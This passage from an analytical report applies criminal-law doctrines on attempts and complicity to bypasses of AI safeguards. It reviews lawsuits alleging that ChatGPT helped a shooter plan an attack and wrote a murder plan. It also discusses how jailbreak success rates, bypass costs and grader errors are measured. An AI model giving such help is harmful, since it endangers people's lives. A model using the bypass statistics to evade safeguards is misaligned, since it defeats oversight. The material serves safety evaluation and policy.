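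Lord Bridge changed his mind a year later, in the House of Lords case *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986). Shivpuri had agreed, for £1,000, to receive a suitcase of drugs from India and distribute the packages. He confessed after his arrest, but the powder was snuff or some similar vegetable matter. Lord Bridge concluded that nobody could sort innocent acts from guilty ones without looking at the actor's mind, since every failed attempt is "objectively innocent" in the sense that no complete offence results. He gave the example of a man who plunges a knife into a bolster on his own bed, which is attempted murder if he thinks the bolster is his enemy but no crime if he knows what it is. The judges upheld Shivpuri's convictions and overruled the decision in Mrs Ryan's case.

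Lord Hailsham was willing to convict Shivpuri without overruling anything. In his view, Shivpuri's whole aim was to defeat customs, whereas Mrs Ryan wanted a cheap video recorder and happened to think it was stolen. Lord Bridge saw the appeal of this distinction but asked how a jury could tell a main intention from an incidental belief. He also pointed out that Mrs Ryan could not have used this excuse if the recorder had really been stolen.

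The rule in *Shivpuri* can produce harsh results. In 1980 the Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reform, acknowledged that a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, thinking it is someone else's, would in theory be guilty of attempted theft, but it thought nobody would bother to prosecute him. Lord Bridge admitted that the prosecution of Mrs Ryan had proved this kind of prediction wrong once, though he expected it to hold in most other cases.

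American drafters dealt with the harsh cases through sentencing. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt, courts also judge attempts on the facts as the defendant believed them to be. A defendant who had not finished acting is guilty under section 5.01 only if they took a substantial step that strongly corroborates a criminal purpose. If an attempt was so inherently unlikely to end in a crime that neither the conduct nor the person presents enough public danger to warrant the usual grading, the judge must sentence for a lesser offence under section 5.05(2) and, in an extreme case, may dismiss the charge.

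Lawyers call an attempt inherently impossible when its method could never work. A common example is trying to kill a neighbour with a spell. Whether the person is dangerous still matters, because someone who learns that spells don't work may try again with a gun.

States have varied the rule. In Arkansas, whose provision appears in Pocket Law's *Mitigation*, defendants have a full defence if the attempt was inherently unlikely to succeed and there was no public danger. Under New Jersey's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, courts instead judge an attempt by the facts as a reasonable person would have believed them to be, which seems to protect people whose plans rested on absurd mistakes.

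### Whether results should affect blame

Courts that convict for an impossible attempt must still decide whether the failure should reduce the sentence. Duff quotes a judge sentencing a man who had thrown corrosive fluid at a girl. The judge "substantially" reduced the sentence because the fluid had not harmed her, but told the man that this was nothing to his credit.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel explains in *Moral Luck* why this is puzzling. Most people think nobody deserves blame for what he could not control. Yet a drunk driver who swerves on to an empty pavement is guilty of a far less serious offence than one who kills a pedestrian there, and a gunman's guilt can depend on whether a bird flew into the path of the bullet. Nagel calls it moral luck when we judge people partly on things beyond their control. He doesn't think we can solve the problem by dropping the principle that blame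 requires control, because the principle seems right each time we apply it. But applying it consistently would leave almost nothing to judge, since luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face.

Lewis regards success as very unreliable evidence of things that do matter, such as how hard a person tried. A careful killer is more likely to succeed than a half-hearted one, but careful plans often fail and careless ones sometimes work. He objects to courts treating success as conclusive when they have other evidence.

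Lewis then suggests a better defence of the present practice. Suppose that courts sentenced every attempted murderer to a lottery in which he ran the same risk of death that he had imposed on his victim. The court could draw straws, or it could re-enact the crime exactly and execute the offender if the stand-in victim died. The most accurate re-enactment would be the crime itself, with death for the offender if his victim died and a short prison sentence if not. Lewis argues that courts with a death penalty for murder already do this, so their practice is just if the lottery would be. He thinks the lottery probably isn't just, but he admits that he can't explain why.

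Nagel and Lewis write about blame, which doesn't apply to a safeguard. Nagel distinguishes blaming a person from judging that a thing is bad, and the puzzle about control arises only for blame. Brakes that fail on an empty road are bad brakes, even though nobody got hurt and brakes have no control over whether they work.

Moral luck is more relevant to developers. Two companies might release models with equally weak safeguards, but only one might attract a user able to do serious damage. An investigator who looked only at results would call that company careless and the other careful, although both took the same risk.

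### Creating a risk without meaning harm

Reckless endangerment is a different model, because a person can commit it without hurting anyone or wanting to. Under the Model Penal Code, it is a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Nagel's drunk driver on the empty pavement is a plausible example, though prosecutors would normally charge him with a driving offence.

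Courts convict people who injure others recklessly as well as those who do it on purpose. Duff therefore finds it puzzling that, when nobody gets hurt, legislators usually have a general offence of attempt, which typically covers only people who meant to do harm, but no general offence of endangerment for people who were reckless. Even the Code's endangerment offence covers only risks of death or serious injury.

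Endangerment seems a much better basis than attempt for judging a developer. A company that releases a model with a weak safeguard does not intend anyone to build a weapon, but it may know of a substantial risk that someone will. Whether the risk is justified depends partly on how useful the model is to everyone else. The company's knowledge also matters, so a developer that ignores a credible report of a bypass is clearly in a different position from one that never heard of it.

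Under an endangerment approach, a bypass counts against the developer only to the extent that it adds to the risk. A trick for extracting facts already in an encyclopaedia would count for very little, but a reliable way past the safeguards of a model that can find unknown software flaws would count for a great deal, even if nobody had used it yet. This approach therefore supports acting before anyone suffers harm, as the conduct-based standard does, but it also requires something like the baseline in an outcome-based standard.

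It is hard to apply for two reasons. In a real prosecution, the danger would usually come through a user's own crime, which raises the separate question of when someone is liable for helping an offender. The risk is also much harder to estimate than the risk of drunk driving. Insurers and police have decades of crash records, but the record for bypassed AI models is short and patchy, so two honest people could disagree widely about whether a given bypass creates a substantial risk.

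### Applying attempt law to a bypass

If the user takes the place of the defendant, several kinds of harmless bypass have a fairly close legal counterpart.

| Legal example | Likely result under the Model Penal Code | Similar bypass |
|---|---|---|
| A thief reaches into an empty pocket | Guilty of an attempt | A user tricks a model into giving bomb instructions, but the steps are wrong. |
| Lady Eldon hides English lace | Guilty of an attempt | A user extracts a supposedly secret recipe that is in any good library. |
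| A man casts a spell on his neighbour | Guilty, but perhaps of a lesser offence, or the judge may dismiss the case | A user unblocks questions about viruses in a model that knows almost nothing about them. |
| A woman goes dancing, thinking it is illegal | Not guilty | A user disguises a question that the developer was happy for the model to answer. |

These comparisons can help locate the disagreement over Fable 5. Moussouris treated the request to fix code much like the dancing, since she thought the model was supposed to do it. Anthropic's comparison with other models made the episode look more like the lace, because the answers were available elsewhere.

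The law of attempts is a reasonable guide to dealing with the user, who has shown what he wants even if he got nothing useful, but a much worse guide to whether the safeguard failed. Under *Shivpuri*, the defendant's intention turns a harmless act into a crime, and a safeguard has no intentions. A man who stabs a bolster is guilty of attempted murder only if he meant to kill someone. The fact that courts punish impossible attempts therefore doesn't show that every bypass is a safeguard failure.

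Red-teaming clearly shows the mismatch between judging an attacker's guilt and judging a safeguard. A red-teamer has permission to attack the safeguard and wants to find its weaknesses so that the developer can repair them. Lord Bridge said that a man who puts his hand into someone's pocket without intending to steal has committed no crime, and by that test the red-teamer is innocent too. But if she gets past the safeguard, the developer learns as much about its weaknesses as it would if a criminal had used the same prompt.

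Some harmless bypasses are also more worrying than harmless attempts because other people can reuse them. Dum's missed shot doesn't help anyone else shoot better, but once a user finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard, others can copy it within minutes and try it on questions that the model answers well. They can do this even if the first user was incompetent or merely curious and got a worthless answer.

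The most useful idea to take from attempt law is that a failure can be evidence of what might happen next time. Under section 5.05(2), it matters both whether an attempt was likely to succeed and whether the person was still dangerous. The equivalent questions for a bypass are why the answer did no harm and whether the same reason would prevent harm next time.

If the bomb instructions were wrong by chance, the next set may be right. If they were wrong because the model knows little about explosives, the danger is small until somebody tries the same trick on a stronger model. An answer that contains only public information is harder to interpret. The user may have asked for nothing else, in which case the trick might work equally well for secret information. But the classifier may have let the answer through because it contained nothing sensitive. In that case the safeguard worked as its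 developer intended, and the apparent bypass is only weak evidence of a flaw.

Testers can often find out whether a bypass that caused no harm was minor or just lucky. Lewis thought it would be nearly impossible for a court to measure the risk behind a particular crime, and his re-enactments were only a thought experiment. But a tester with access to the model can send the same prompt a thousand times, use it with harder questions and then try it on a stronger model. If the answers are still useless after a serious effort, the original bypass was probably minor, but if a few of them would help an attacker, the first answer was harmless only by luck.

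Until someone runs those tests, the bypass may be the best evidence available. If the model can find unknown flaws in hospital software, that evidence may justify temporary restrictions while testers investigate.

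## What the law of facilitation says about giving harmful help

Unlike a pickpocket or a drug courier, the developer of an AI model that helps a criminal does not commit the crime itself. Legal systems have separate rules for people who help offenders. These rules fit a model and its developer better than the law of attempts does, because they cover two parties and the help one gives the other. But legal systems disagree about whether giving help is enough for guilt or whether the help must also have made a difference.

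Suppose a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man who has told her he will burgle a house that night. He might use it to force the back door, find the door unlocked and leave the crowbar in his van, or lose his nerve and stay at home. The shopkeeper does the same thing in each case, but whether she has committed a crime can depend on what he does and on the jurisdiction.

### Three rules about a crowbar

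In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation if she believes she is probably helping someone who intends a crime, gives him the "means or opportunity" for it, and "in fact aids" him to commit a felony, according to the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*. Prosecutors must therefore prove that a felony took place and that the help contributed to it. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony under *Criminal facilitation in the second degree* if the crime is in the gravest class, which includes murder. The helper can't defend herself by arguing that the person she helped has not been convicted, or that she did not share his criminal intent, according to FindLaw's *Criminal facilitation; no defense*.

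In England, by contrast, a person can be liable for helping with a crime whether or not anyone goes on to commit it, under section 49(1) of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. Sections 44 to 46 make it an offence to do something "capable of encouraging or assisting" a crime if the person intends it to help, or believes that the crime will happen and that the act will help. The maximum penalty is usually the same as for the crime itself.

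The Model Penal Code also does not require that the help work. Under section 2.06(3), a person is an accomplice if she aids, agrees to aid or attempts to aid a crime with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. If the other person never attempts the crime, the would-be helper is still guilty of an attempt under section 5.01(3).

The results for a shopkeeper who wants the burglary to succeed are as follows.

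| | New York's facilitation offence | Serious Crime Act 2007 | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| He forces the door with the crowbar | Guilty of facilitation | Guilty of assisting | Guilty of burglary |
| He finds the door unlocked | Probably not guilty | Guilty of assisting | Guilty of burglary |
| He stays at home | Not guilty | Guilty of assisting | Guilty of attempted burglary |

New York's rule resembles an outcome-based standard that counts only realized harm. The English rule is closer to a capability test with no baseline, because the help must be capable of assisting an offender, regardless of what else the offender could have used. That requirement means the English rule is not purely conduct-based. If a model gives out bomb instructions that could never work, it is doubtful whether they are capable of assisting anyone, although they might still encourage the recipient.

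The Code comes closest to punishing conduct alone, since even useless help can count, but guilt still depends on the helper's purpose. It therefore gives no more reason than the law on impossible attempts does to treat every bypass as a failure.

### Judge Tally's telegram

Even courts that require actual help do not require it to be indispensable. A well-known American authority is *State ex rel. Attorney General v. Tally, Judge*, which the Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 1894. Four men named Skelton had set out to kill Robert Ross, who had had an affair with a sister of three of them. Ross was on his way to catch a train at Stevenson, and a relative telegraphed a warning to him there. John Tally, a local judge who had married another of the sisters, telegraphed the operator, asking him not to let Ross get away. The operator saw Ross's carriage coming but went upstairs instead of warning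 him, and the Skeltons shot Ross dead. They did not know about Tally's telegram.

The court held that help is enough for guilt if it makes the crime easier. Ross might well have died even if he had received the warning, but Tally was still guilty if he had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even one that Ross would probably not have taken. The court removed Tally from office.

The court in Tally's case did require that the help have had some effect. In an earlier Alabama case, a man had shouted encouragement to a mob that was trying to kill a prisoner, and the court had refused to treat this as aid without proof that someone in the mob heard him. One judge dissented in Tally's case, partly because of the baseline, meaning what would have happened without Tally's help. He doubted that the operator would have delivered the warning before the shooting began.

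The *Tally* rule is a problem for developers who argue that help doesn't count if the user could have found it elsewhere. If a model gives an attacker in one minute a plan that would have taken him a week of library research, it has made his crime easier, and it is no defence that he would have got the plan eventually.

The answer is less clear if another model would have given him the same plan just as quickly. The Alabama judges did not have to consider a case in which someone else was ready to send the same telegram. They also spoke of a chance that Ross would have had without Tally's help, and in such a case he would not have had it.

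Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that people often help with crimes that have more causes than they need, so it makes little sense to ask which cause produced the crime. For complicity, he requires only that the help was a potential cause. Dyson sets a stricter test in *The Contribution of Complicity*, arguing that assistance must contribute significantly to the crime, though the crime might have happened without it. Neither test would automatically excuse a helper just because another helper was available.

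Developers can reasonably reply that *Tally* is a rule about blame. A court uses it after a crime to decide whom to hold responsible. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know how much that would reduce the danger, which depends on what attackers could use instead. Anthropic's comparison with other models was therefore relevant to whether switching off Fable 5 made anyone safer. The same comparison would have been a much weaker defence if someone had used Fable's exploit code to attack a hospital.

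When courts assign blame, they have good reason to ignore whether someone else would have given the same help. If they considered it, and ten dealers were all willing to sell a gun to the same murderer, the one who sold it could escape blame by pointing to the other nine. Using baselines to measure risk creates a similar problem. If eight models can write the same exploit, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing all eight might change a lot. A baseline is therefore a sensible guide to a decision about one model, but it can mislead a regulator making rules for all of them.

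*Tally* also suggests a better way to measure capability gain. Help can matter a great deal even to someone who could have succeeded without it, so trials with human participants should record the time and effort a model saves as well as whether participants could have finished the task without the model.

### What the helper knows or wants

Most people who sell crowbars to burglars don't know it, and they commit no crime. A shopkeeper who knows about the burglary but cares only about being paid is a harder case. She is not an accomplice under the Model Penal Code, because she doesn't have the purpose of helping the crime. New York's facilitation offence covers her if she believes she is probably helping a criminal and the crowbar does help him commit the crime. In England, section 44 would not cover her, because foreseeing a result is not the same as intending it, but section 45 would if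 she believed that he would commit the burglary and that the crowbar would help.

A large AI company can be nearly certain that a few of its millions of users will commit crimes with the model's help, but it usually doesn't know which users or which crimes. New York's facilitation offence is hard to apply to that kind of knowledge, because it concerns help to a person who intends to commit a crime, and the company may not have a particular person in mind.

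Section 46 of the English Act seems to reach further. It covers people who believe that they will be helping with at least one of several offences, even if they don't know which. Read literally, it might cover a general-purpose AI company, and perhaps a chain of hardware shops too. The main protection is section 50, which exempts defendants from liability if they prove that they acted reasonably. Courts must consider the seriousness of the expected crime and the defendant's claimed purpose. A developer would presumably point to the model's benefits and safeguards, so good safeguards could protect the company even when one of them had failed.

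How English courts would apply these sections to AI is uncertain. A House of Commons committee called the offences "tortuous" in its *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013), borrowing the word from the Court of Appeal.

Assistance under section 65 of the Act also includes failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty, and the Model Penal Code has a similar rule for people with a legal duty to prevent a crime. A developer that let its safeguards weaken might therefore be assisting crime, but only if it already had a legal duty to maintain them.

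Prosecutors would normally have to show that a person at the company had guilty knowledge, even though a model's answer can itself look like knowing help, particularly if the user has announced his plans. Monitoring can make this easier to show. If a classifier flags a conversation and an employee reads it, that employee knows about the user, and the company can no longer say it knew only in general that some people misuse its products.

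### Civil claims for aiding and abetting

Victims can also sue helpers for damages, but the US Supreme Court has made this difficult when the helper offers an ordinary service to everyone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. A federal terrorism statute allows claims against anyone who knowingly provides substantial assistance. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies, though they knew that Islamic State supporters used their services, had treated them much like other users and had no real connection to the attack. The judges allowed strong evidence of either knowledge or assistance to partly make up for weak evidence of the other.

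Mexico lost a similar case two years later, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which it accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who sold weapons to traffickers. The court, again unanimous, said that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers had aided, and that failing to police the dealers was not enough. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a copyright case, the court held that an internet provider was not liable for piracy merely because it kept serving customers it knew were pirating. The provider had to intend that they use its service for piracy.

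These rulings make it hard to argue that a developer aids every attacker who uses a model with weak safeguards. However, each concerned a different area of federal law, and state courts don't have to follow them in ordinary negligence cases. A chatbot also writes its own answer to the attacker's question, whereas Twitter carried messages that Islamic State's supporters had written, and a gun maker may never deal with the person who fires the gun. In that respect a chatbot's help is more like Tally's telegram, but Tally knew about the murder plan and wanted it to succeed.

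### Investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI

Several cases, mostly against OpenAI, now test these ideas. The most detailed cases involve Phoenix Ikner, a student charged with an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised him on where and when he would find the most potential victims, and on which gun and ammunition to use, according to Fortune (2026).

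Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Under Florida law, someone who aids a crime is as responsible as the person who commits or attempts it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person actually helped and, normally, meant the crime to happen. That intent would be very hard to show for anyone at OpenAI. Prosecutors have subpoenaed the company's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, along with charts of its managers, so they seem interested in what people there knew and decided. OpenAI denies responsibility, and it does not appear to have been charged.

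Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May. Her claims against the company are for negligence, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*, so she has to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care, that it broke that duty, and that this caused her husband's death, but not that anyone there wanted the attack. In her *Complaint* (2026), Joshi says that ChatGPT should have refused to take part in the conversations and, separately, that it should have alerted a human that the police might need to investigate.

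Some of the help Joshi describes is information a gun owner might innocently ask for. ChatGPT allegedly identified Ikner's weapons from photographs, told him his Glock pistol had no safety catch and explained how to load a shotgun. She argues that the conversations, taken together, would have shown any thinking person what he was planning. A standard applied to one answer at a time would probably miss this.

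Causation may be her biggest problem. By her own account, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back to his car for the Glock, so the advice about loading the shotgun seems to have contributed nothing to the deaths. According to PBS, the suit also alleges that he asked when the student union was busiest. The answer may have helped him, but a student could have worked it out himself. Under *Tally*, a small contribution would be enough, but a negligence plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The argument that the same information was available elsewhere is therefore stronger in a negligence case than in a criminal trial.

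That argument largely doesn't apply to the claim about alerting a human. Ikner might have found the same facts with a search engine, but that doesn't affect whether a call to the police would have stopped him.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the shooter's plans and that the law did not require it to alert anybody (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She also expects OpenAI to rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish, and she argues that ChatGPT's answers are OpenAI's own work. The two sides were still exchanging arguments in mid-October, and no ruling appears to have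 followed. A survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

The lawsuits over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 centre on an alleged failure to warn. Teachers, students and a principal allege that OpenAI knew the suspect was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to tell the authorities (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). The province has sued too, claiming that the company's leaders rejected their staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If that is true, OpenAI's monitoring found the danger and its managers failed to act. On this theory, the plaintiffs need to prove that OpenAI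 had a duty to warn and that a warning would have prevented the shooting, but not that a refusal failed or that any answer was useful.

These cases are at an early stage in California's federal courts. By early September OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to consumers, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge, as Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*.

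A more recent suit from North Carolina involves both an obvious failure to refuse and a claim of actual help. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that the suit alleges ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. The plaintiff would still have to show that the plan or the delusions contributed to the harm.

Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state accuses them of aiding and abetting mass shooters, marketing ChatGPT as safe, and failing to warn users of its dangers (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). It might be able to win on the marketing claim without proving that any answer helped a killer. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman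 suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until it adds more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The court does not appear to have ruled on his request.

Uthmeier also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots aid or abet crimes. His proposal would apply to firms with "practical control" over a model's design, training, deployment and safety settings. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and suspension of a company's activity in the state (WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026)). Control is much easier to prove than a shared criminal purpose. If Florida's legislators consider the proposal, they will have to decide whether a chatbot must "in fact aid" a crime, as in New York,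 or only be capable of assisting one, as in England.

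## Measuring how often and at what cost safeguards are bypassed

People who test safeguards mostly measure how often an attacker gets past them and how much time or money that takes. Unlike someone suing over a chatbot's help, they don't have to connect an answer to an injury. These measures belong to the conduct-based standard, and they are popular partly because a tester can quickly send a model thousands of prompts without waiting for a crime to occur. But the results depend on choices that are rarely reported beside the headline number, so two careful teams can test the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

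### What goes into an attack success rate

If a grader counts 6 successes in 200 attempts, the attack success rate is 3%. The rate for the same model can vary with what the tester asks for, who grades the answers, how many tries the attacker gets and how skilled the attacker is.

The choice of requests can greatly change the result. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, says testers took five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes to get other harmful content. A developer that has put most of its effort into biology will therefore look strong when tested on biological requests and weak when tested on others.

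Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for the networking company Cisco, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Cisco reports success rates between 2.19% and 64.91% for single prompts and between 7.89% and 88.30% for conversations. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so a customer who chose the safest model by the single-prompt test might not have chosen the safest one for conversations.

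The industry consortium MLCommons tries to remove some of this variation by comparing each model with itself. In the benchmark described in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the same grader scores a model's safety on ordinary harmful requests and again under attack, and the difference is called the "resilience gap". In the draft version, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack for 39 text models and by 25.27 points for five models that also accept images.

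A small gap does not necessarily mean that a model is safe. A model whose score falls from 50 to 45 has a gap of only 5 points, but it is far less safe under attack than one whose score falls from 95 to 75, a gap of 20. MLCommons also warns that the draft covers only English and single exchanges, and that its grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons withheld the models' names. Maple and colleagues have since described the design of a full version, but MLCommons does not appear to have published results from it.

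### One try or a hundred

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, estimates the chance that a single attempt will break a safeguard. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some of the most current public figures. The tracker's misuse benchmarks cover 54 models and include both single prompts and longer conversations. For requests about chemical weapons, the estimated chance in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for its GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

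These numbers look small, but an attacker can try again. If tries are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the chemical weapons figures, this gives the following results.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
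| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

The table treats tries as independent, but real ones are not. If every prompt has a 1.4% chance of getting through each time, the table is right. But a 1.4% average could also mean that 1.4% of prompts get through every time and the rest never do, in which case sending the same prompt a hundred times is no more likely to work than sending it once. Real prompts presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, so the table probably overstates the danger from a person who merely repeats himself, though it may understate the danger from one who learns from each refusal. A developer that closes suspicious accounts might also stop someone well before the hundredth try.

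Gray Swan also runs public contests with prizes for breaking models whose names are hidden. In the latest, held in late November, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Success is spread unevenly among attackers. In one set of contest totals, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which produced a break. At that rate, someone who sent 100 independent messages would have a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up early, but differences in skill seem likely to explain part of the gap.

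Gray Swan counts each message in these totals as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in one break has a success rate of 10%. Counting whole conversations instead would give 100%.

### The price of a reliable bypass

A bypass rate per attempt doesn't measure what the attacker has to spend. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, has tried to estimate this cost in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 building blocks of known bypasses and combined them into 1,500 candidate techniques, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. The test set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. The team first tried each candidate on a small sample and dropped those that did badly. A candidate that worked on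 at least 75% of a domain's full set counted as a universal bypass.

They tested the four leading models below in July 2026. The dollar figures are FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would spend on average to find one universal bypass by random search.

| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
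| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is only an estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, FAR.AI can conclude only that the true share that would work is probably no higher than about 0.3%. There might be no such bypass to find.

In the expert's results, the share of candidates that were universal rose from about 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an experienced attacker could spend much less than the table suggests. Someone without FAR.AI's tools would probably spend more, because the estimates are for an attacker who already has them. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the figures measure how hard a bypass is to find and are not a market price.

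The ranking is more trustworthy than the individual prices. Timm and colleagues also calculated the cost in other ways, which changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models. The gap between the two pairs is also too large for small grading errors to explain. It is less clear how well the ranking holds against stronger attacks, because FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's responses. Those methods cost more but can work well against the best-defended models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since July.

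Official testers more often report how long a bypass takes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass the safeguards of two models released six months apart, although the institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Davies gives figures of ten minutes and seven hours, probably for the same comparison. According to CNAS, the institute took six hours to find a universal bypass of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The institute's first bypass of Fable 5 also took only hours.

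These times are hard to compare with other teams' results. CNAS reports that in January 2026 red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 cumulative hours without finding a universal bypass. Those hours presumably combine the work of many people of varying ability, whereas the institute's six hours came from specialists. Such figures also go out of date quickly. The next month, the institute developed an automated attack that, in CNAS's view, made bypasses easier to find again.

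Official bypass times for new models may become scarcer. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. The institute does not appear to have published bypass times for either company's newest models.

### Graders that miss answers or refuse to read them

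Several hundred thousand answers are too many to read by hand, so testers usually have another AI model grade them. Timm and colleagues used three automated graders to assess whether an answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a bypass only if it passed all three, which excluded polite but empty answers.

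In a sample of 600 answers that people also judged, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real bypasses. These misses make it harder for a technique to reach the 75% score needed to count as universal. If the graders missed bypasses at the same rate across all requests, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that score. In biology, the graders missed about a third of real bypasses, so even a technique that never failed would score only about 67%.

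The errors are evidently not spread so evenly, because the team found ten universal bypasses for biology in an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, a result of zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted bypasses. They argue that the errors were similar enough across models for the comparison to hold, which seems right for gaps as large as those they found.

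Graders can also refuse to grade, because many have safety training that an answer about nerve agents, for example, may trigger. FAR.AI had open models rate its requests while preparing them, because proprietary models frequently declined. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) therefore recorded a grader's refusals separately from its judgements and had people settle selected cases.

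Suppose a grader reads 100 answers, counts 20 as successful bypasses, rejects 70 and refuses to score 10. The reported bypass rate will be 20% if the tester treats the refusals as failed attacks and 22% if the tester drops them, but the true rate is 30% if all ten were bypasses. Graders probably refuse to score the most dangerous answers most often, so treating refusals as failed attacks may undercount the bypasses that matter most.

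### Testing one layer or the whole system

The rate for one layer of a safeguard can differ greatly from the rate for the whole safeguard. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, and that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%. Yet FAR.AI found no universal bypass of Sol. OpenAI gives its figures while discussing refusal training, so they probably exclude the classifiers around the model. OpenAI and FAR.AI also used different prompts.

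It is tempting to work out the strength of the whole system by multiplying. If each of two layers lets through 10% of attacks, together they might let through 1%. But this is true only if the layers fail on unrelated prompts. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, the combined rate for layers that see the same prompt is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

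With two 10% layers and a correlation of 0.5, the combined rate is 5.5%, more than five times the hoped-for 1%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around small, older open models and compared the complete system's performance with estimates combined from separate tests of each layer. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than estimated. The system also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60%. Companies' current systems may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to attack the whole system rather than rely on estimates from separate layers.

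The same experiment shows how much a measured success rate depends on the attack used. One classifier cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier.

### What counts as universal

In April, the AI Security Institute's bypass of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic conversations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 candidates on the same model and found no universal bypass.

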